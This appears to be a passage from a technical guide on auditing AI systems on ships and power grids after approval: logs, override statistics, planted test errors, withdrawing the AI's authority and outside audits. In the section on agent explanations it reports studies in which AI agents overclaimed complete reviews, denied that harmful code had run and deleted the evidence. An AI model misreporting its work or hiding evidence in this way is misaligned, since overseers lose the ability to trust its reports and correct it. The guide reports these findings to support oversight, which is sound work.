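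A technical report contains guidance, so a supplier can't claim to comply with it as it can with a standard. ISO and IEC have been drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to contain requirements. A company should check whether it has been published, and in what form, before citing it in a contract. Until the company can cite those requirements, it and its regulator have to agree on requirements themselves, and the approval basis in the MASS Code is a sensible place to write them down.

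## Auditing the AI in service and withdrawing its authority

A flag state approves a ship as it is at the time. Over the following years the supplier updates the software, new officers join and the traffic changes, so the company has to keep checking whether the AI should keep its authority. The company needs records for these checks and a plan for what to do if the AI fails them.

### Records and surveys

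Under paragraph 9.10 of IMO's MASS Code, a ship's logs should contain enough detail to restore a complete record of its operations, including automated decisions. The owner should keep them for at least 30 days, protect them during an incident, and give them to the flag state and accident investigators on request. A remote operations centre should also have tamper-proof storage.

Thirty days may be enough for an investigator who arrives soon after a collision, but it is too short for problems that develop slowly. Under paragraph 5.2.2, surveyors should inspect and test the autonomous functions every year, which includes checking operating records. If the owner keeps records for only the minimum 30 days, the surveyors will see one month out of twelve. Camera recordings take up a lot of space, so an owner could keep everything for 30 days and then only part of it for several years. That part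 should include close encounters, overrides, fallbacks and a random sample of ordinary hours. Without the sample, engineers can't tell how often the same conditions passed without trouble.

The Code also calls for a new survey after major modifications, which may include software updates that could affect a system's "compatibility, security and stability". The list omits performance, so a supplier could argue that no survey is due after retraining that leaves the camera system compatible, secure and stable but worse at detecting unlit boats. The flag state could disagree, since the list is not exhaustive, but the owner should settle beforehand which updates count as major modifications. If the supplier releases updates every week, the owner can ask for two tested releases a year, with exceptions for urgent security repairs.

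### What an agent's log must add

For a fixed controller, the inputs, the outputs and the software version are usually enough to replay a decision. An agent also chooses what to read and which tools to use, so its log has to contain more. Zhang and colleagues would save the inputs, the retrieved documents, the model version and the seed, a number that sets the model's random choices. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, survey 71 works on recording what agents do, and their list is longer. For a grid agent, the log should contain:

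- the instructions and measurements, exactly as the agent received them
- the documents and stored notes it retrieved, in that day's version
- the model version, the seed and the other settings
- every tool call, with its exact values and the result
- messages to and from other agents
- the name of any dispatcher who approved or refused an action

Investigators can easily overlook an agent's stored notes. Suppose an agent ignores a real alarm because it has kept a note that this alarm is usually false. A log of measurements and commands would show the alarm and no response, and investigators might never find out about the note. They need to know both what influenced a decision and what supported it. Wang and colleagues separate the two because a false note can cause an action without being evidence for it.

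The company should save the agent's outputs as well as the seed, because a supplier's servers may not reproduce the outputs exactly. CISA and its partner agencies also want the logs to identify the AI separately from people and other machines. If an agent works through a dispatcher's account, nobody can tell afterwards which of them opened a line.

A separate system should write the log, and the agent should be unable to change it. To make changes detectable, each entry can include a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to alter all the later codes too, and comparing the log with a copy kept elsewhere will reveal the change. Wang and colleagues found that developers rarely report this kind of protection.

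### Why an agent's explanation does not replace the log

After a bad switching order, the quickest way to investigate is to ask the agent why it gave the order. The agent will probably answer fluently, but its answer may be wrong, even about what it did.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, such as a software repository or a collection of mathematical proofs. Every set was small enough for the models to read in full. They then compared the agents' final reports with the records of their tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had read no distinctive line from at least one file. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap in its report. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects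 at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file.

Nobody had pressured these agents to hide anything. An AI model judged what each report claimed and may have misjudged some, but the count of unread files came directly from the records. Similarly, a grid agent that has to simulate 200 line failures might run only 150 and report that the grid is secure. A dispatcher who reads only the report will believe it, but a simple program could find the shortfall by counting the simulations in the log.

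*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* reports similar results for security. The 2026 study put a harmful file where an agent's program could load it in place of a genuine software library. The harmful code ran in 62 trials. Agents expressed awareness of the risk at some point in 46 of these, but only 13 final reports mentioned the problem. Independent logs showed that some reports falsely denied that the code had run. Some agents had also deleted or overwritten the file showing that it had run, so an inspector checking only what was left on the computer would have been misled too.

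The reasoning that many models write out before they act can leave out information that influenced them, even though it seems more trustworthy than an explanation afterwards. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) summarises tests in which researchers added an answer to the question as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025 and newer ones may have different rates, but a company would have to measure a newer model's rate before relying on its reasoning.

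People also explain their own actions badly, which is one reason accident investigators compare a pilot's account with the flight recorder. An AI agent's explanation is likewise useful as a lead to check. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, show how to check an explanation by changing the input. In 26 of 30 answers, a model wrongly described the range of numbers that a short program returns. When the researchers renamed two of the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had probably caused the error.

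Engineers can use logged inputs to test an agent's explanation of its decision. If its stated reason for opening a line was a high temperature reading, they can lower the reading in a simulator and see whether the agent still opens the line. They should run both the original and altered inputs many times, because the agent's output varies. A supplier may instead offer a tool that reads the model's internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues tried three such tools, and none improved an AI investigator's predictions of how changed inputs would affect a model.

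Some checks need no explanation. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports experiments in which agents sometimes called the right tool with a wrong value in a valid format. When that happened, they failed two thirds of the tasks they would otherwise have solved. If a dispatcher asks about line 14 and the agent simulates line 41, software can catch the error by comparing the request with the log.

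Summaries of logs can be wrong too. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave models a calculator that sometimes returned false results. The models often replaced a false result without using the calculator again. This stopped the error, but the software that labelled the logs recorded that no check had taken place. An auditor given a table of such labels should therefore also read some of the logs.

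### Reading the override rate

Each time officers overrule the AI, they give the company a measurement. Suppose officers on the coastal ship normally override 4 of the navigation system's 400 decisions a month, and in the month after an update they override 12 (illustrative figures). If overrides happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* overrides is

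e^(−4) × 4^k / k!

Adding this up for 12 or more gives a probability of about 0.0009. Chance alone would produce such a month about once in 1,000 months, so the company should look for a cause.

Something other than the update may be the cause. If traffic doubled the number of decisions to 800, the company should expect 8 overrides, and 12 or more would occur in about one month in nine. More fog, or a new officer who trusts the system less, might also have led to more overrides. The officers may also have watched more carefully because they knew about the update.

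Engineers can test this more directly by running the month's logged inputs through the old and new versions. An experienced master can then judge the decisions on which the two versions differ. If the old version makes the same 12 proposals, the update did not cause them.

A company that checks the count every month needs a threshold for investigating. The table compares two, for a ship that averages 4 overrides.

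| Investigate at | False alarms, if the rate is still 4 | Chance of noticing in one month that the rate has doubled to 8 | Within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 2.1% of months | 41% | 79% |
| 12 or more | 0.09% of months | 11% | 30% |

The threshold of 12 misses a doubled rate most of the time. But with 50 ships, a threshold of 9 would cause about 13 false alarms a year, compared with one every two years for 12. The company could use the lower threshold to start a replay, which takes few resources, and the higher one to reduce the system's authority until engineers find the cause.

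A fall is harder to interpret than a rise. At an average of 4, chance would produce a month with no overrides about once in 55 months. If zero becomes normal, the AI may have improved, or the officers may have stopped looking. The company can only tell which if it also knows the catch rate:

wrong proposals ≈ correct overrides / catch rate

Suppose that correct overrides fall from 4 to 2 a month and the catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. The estimated number of wrong proposals then rises from about 7 to 10 a month, and the number officers miss rises from about 3 to 8. The AI has become worse even though overrides have halved. Before applying the formula, an experienced master should remove the overrides in which the officer was wrong, since the formula counts only correct ones.

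### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

To measure the catch rate, the company needs proposals it already knows are wrong. Airports have long tested screeners this way. Few passengers carry weapons, so screeners can go a long time without seeing one. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. This raises the share of bags that appear to contain a prohibited item to about 2–4%, according to CASRA (2021), a Swiss research centre for aviation security. Many countries require the method, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too much.

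There is good evidence that planted errors measure real detection ability. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners' results on these images predicted their performance in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 (1 would mean no random error), as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them.

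The method can also show when attention declines. CASRA (2018) describes a study of projection data in which screeners' detection began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high.

At four exercises a month, a ship would need about two years to collect 100 results for one officer, by which time the officer and the AI will probably both have changed. An older airport study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, strongly recommends pooling data. A shipowner could pool results from 25 officers to reach 100 in a month, but this would measure the fleet's catch rate, not any one officer's. With a smaller sample, such as 30 planted errors of which officers catch 3, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 26%, so the company wouldn't know whether it was above the 15% at which approval broke even in the earlier example.

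The planted errors also have to look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners found visible flaws or unrealistic scenarios in 34% of a sample of projected images. An officer who can recognise a planted proposal by its odd wording or timing will catch it without checking the course. The best source of planted errors is the AI's own past mistakes, moved to other places and times. Someone should also confirm that each planted proposal is wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* reports that the answer stored as correct contradicted the question in 38% of the verifiable tasks.

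Airports can plant errors during real work because a projected image of a gun can't hurt anyone. A ship can plant them only where something else stops the wrong proposal from being carried out. For example, the company could add a voyage plan that crosses a shoal to the plans awaiting the master's approval, and have software withdraw it as soon as she approves it. Wrong avoidance turns should be tested in a simulator, but officers expect trouble there, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high. The company should also tell officers that it plants errors and that they must treat every error as real, because an officer who assumes that a real mistake is a test may let it through.

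### When to reduce the AI's authority

CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds in advance for going back to a system without AI. A company that waits for an incident to set them will be deciding under pressure, with a schedule to keep. Four events should reduce the AI's authority without further debate:

| Event | What changes at once | Who runs the function | What restores the authority |
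|---|---|---|---|
| The model, memory or tools have changed | The new version only advises | Officers, or the old version if it is still available | Passing the tests for the change, and a survey where one is due |
| Nobody can explain an action | An officer must approve every action of that kind | Officers, with the AI proposing | Engineers reproduce the action from the log and correct its cause |
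| The AI has broken a limit | The AI loses its connection to the equipment | The back-up controller, then officers | Engineers find out why the limit didn't hold |
| Officers have failed a takeover drill | The company adds an officer or takes the function back | Officers | Passing a new series of drills |

The first rule needs care with agents, because engineers would never finish checking one that stores a note on every shift. The company can hold new notes until a dispatcher has read them, add them once a month, and then run one round of tests.

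How the owner should respond to blocked attempts also depends on the system. A learned controller may reach the edge of its range every day, so the owner should watch for a rise in the number of blocked attempts. An agent that tries even once to use a tool outside its authority should lose its access until someone knows why.

The company granted the system its authority on the assumption that an officer could take over, so a failed drill is a reason to reduce that authority even if the officers were entirely at fault and the system worked perfectly. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues make regular drills without the agent a condition for keeping its highest levels of autonomy.

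Any officer on watch should be able to withdraw the AI's authority immediately, without giving a reason first. The master should decide whether to withdraw it for the rest of the voyage, and the company should decide for the whole fleet, because a pattern may be visible only across many ships. Restoring authority should be harder, requiring both the master's agreement and a decision by someone who is not responsible for the ship's schedule. Shipping companies already have a suitable candidate, since the ISM Code requires them to name a *designated person* ashore with direct access to top management. The AI should not be able to restore its own authority.

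If a ship sails with a single officer on watch, withdrawing the system leaves it one watchkeeper short. The owner should specify in the operating envelope what happens then. For instance, the master joins the watch, the ship slows down, and it goes to the nearest suitable port if the system is still off after 12 hours. Unless danger is imminent, the officer should wait for a quiet moment to withdraw the system, and she can often leave the cameras running to help with the lookout.

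If 40 ships run the same software and one of them makes a turn that nobody can explain, the other 39 probably have the same fault. But if the company switches off the software on all of them at once, 39 crews lose a lookout on the same night. Until engineers find the cause, it may be safer for crews to approve each turn in open water and steer by hand in channels. A grid company has to keep enough licensed dispatchers to run the grid without its AI agents. Otherwise, it will find it very hard to withdraw the agents' authority, even if its rules require it to.

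### Who checks the company

A company that audits its own AI has a conflict of interest, because it also bears the cost of any problems the audit finds. Outside auditors reduce this conflict, but they differ in how independent they are and when they can act.

Accident investigators usually have the least at stake, because agencies such as the Australian Transport Safety Bureau neither approve equipment nor punish anyone. Under paragraph 9.10.5 of the MASS Code, they can ask for a ship's logs. But they normally investigate only after an accident, so they may never examine a ship whose overrides have tripled if it doesn't have one.

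A flag state can act earlier, through surveys. But it approved the ship, so a bad finding may reflect badly on its own judgement, and it may lose fees if the owner moves the ship to another country's register. The Code makes moving a little harder, because the ship's certificate lapses on transfer and the new state should be "fully satisfied" before it issues another. The owner can still look for a more lenient state that will grant one.

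Nuclear inspection comes closest to continuous auditing. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has long stationed its own inspectors at operating plants, where they can watch the control room and read records on an ordinary day. It moves them between plants to keep them independent. Shipping has nothing similar, but an owner could copy part of this arrangement by giving an outside auditor permanent access to the logs and letting the auditor choose which days to examine. The company's board should hire the auditor for a fixed term, and the auditor should report to the board, the officers and the flag state. The auditor also needs to know how to read an agent's log, which few people can do yet.

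### Audits of AI developers

Governments have begun to arrange outside audits of the companies that develop AI models. Illinois's SB 315 provides for such audits from 2028, and California's registry of AI auditors should make auditors easier to find, though being listed doesn't prove that an auditor is skilled. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that includes outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a grid company can't rely on it to force a supplier to accept an audit. Anyone citing these measures in a contract should check their current texts.

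Even a thorough audit of a developer does not certify an installation. Suppose an auditor confirms in March that a developer tested its model for dangerous abilities and followed its own safety policy. In June a grid company connects the model to its switching software, lets it read outage notices and tells it to restore supply as fast as possible. The auditor could not have examined this setup in March, so the audit provides no evidence about whether the shield blocks an overload, whether the agent can change a line's limit, or how many wrong orders the dispatchers catch.

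Instructions alone can change how a model behaves. Smyth and colleagues found that agents covered more of the files when they had to delegate part of the review to other agents. A second company using the same model with different instructions would therefore need its own tests.

An auditor of the installation usually can't see the model's training data, which helped investigators find a hidden objective in the experiment by Marks and colleagues. Both this audit and the developer's are therefore useful to a company that buys an agent. The company should ask which version the developer's auditor examined, whether the audit covered use with tools, and what the developer refused to show. CISA and its partners add that suppliers should tell customers when they discover that an AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The purchase contract should set a deadline for that notice.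 The company should respond to a notice as it would to an unexplained action, by having officers approve every action of that kind until engineers have dealt with the fault.
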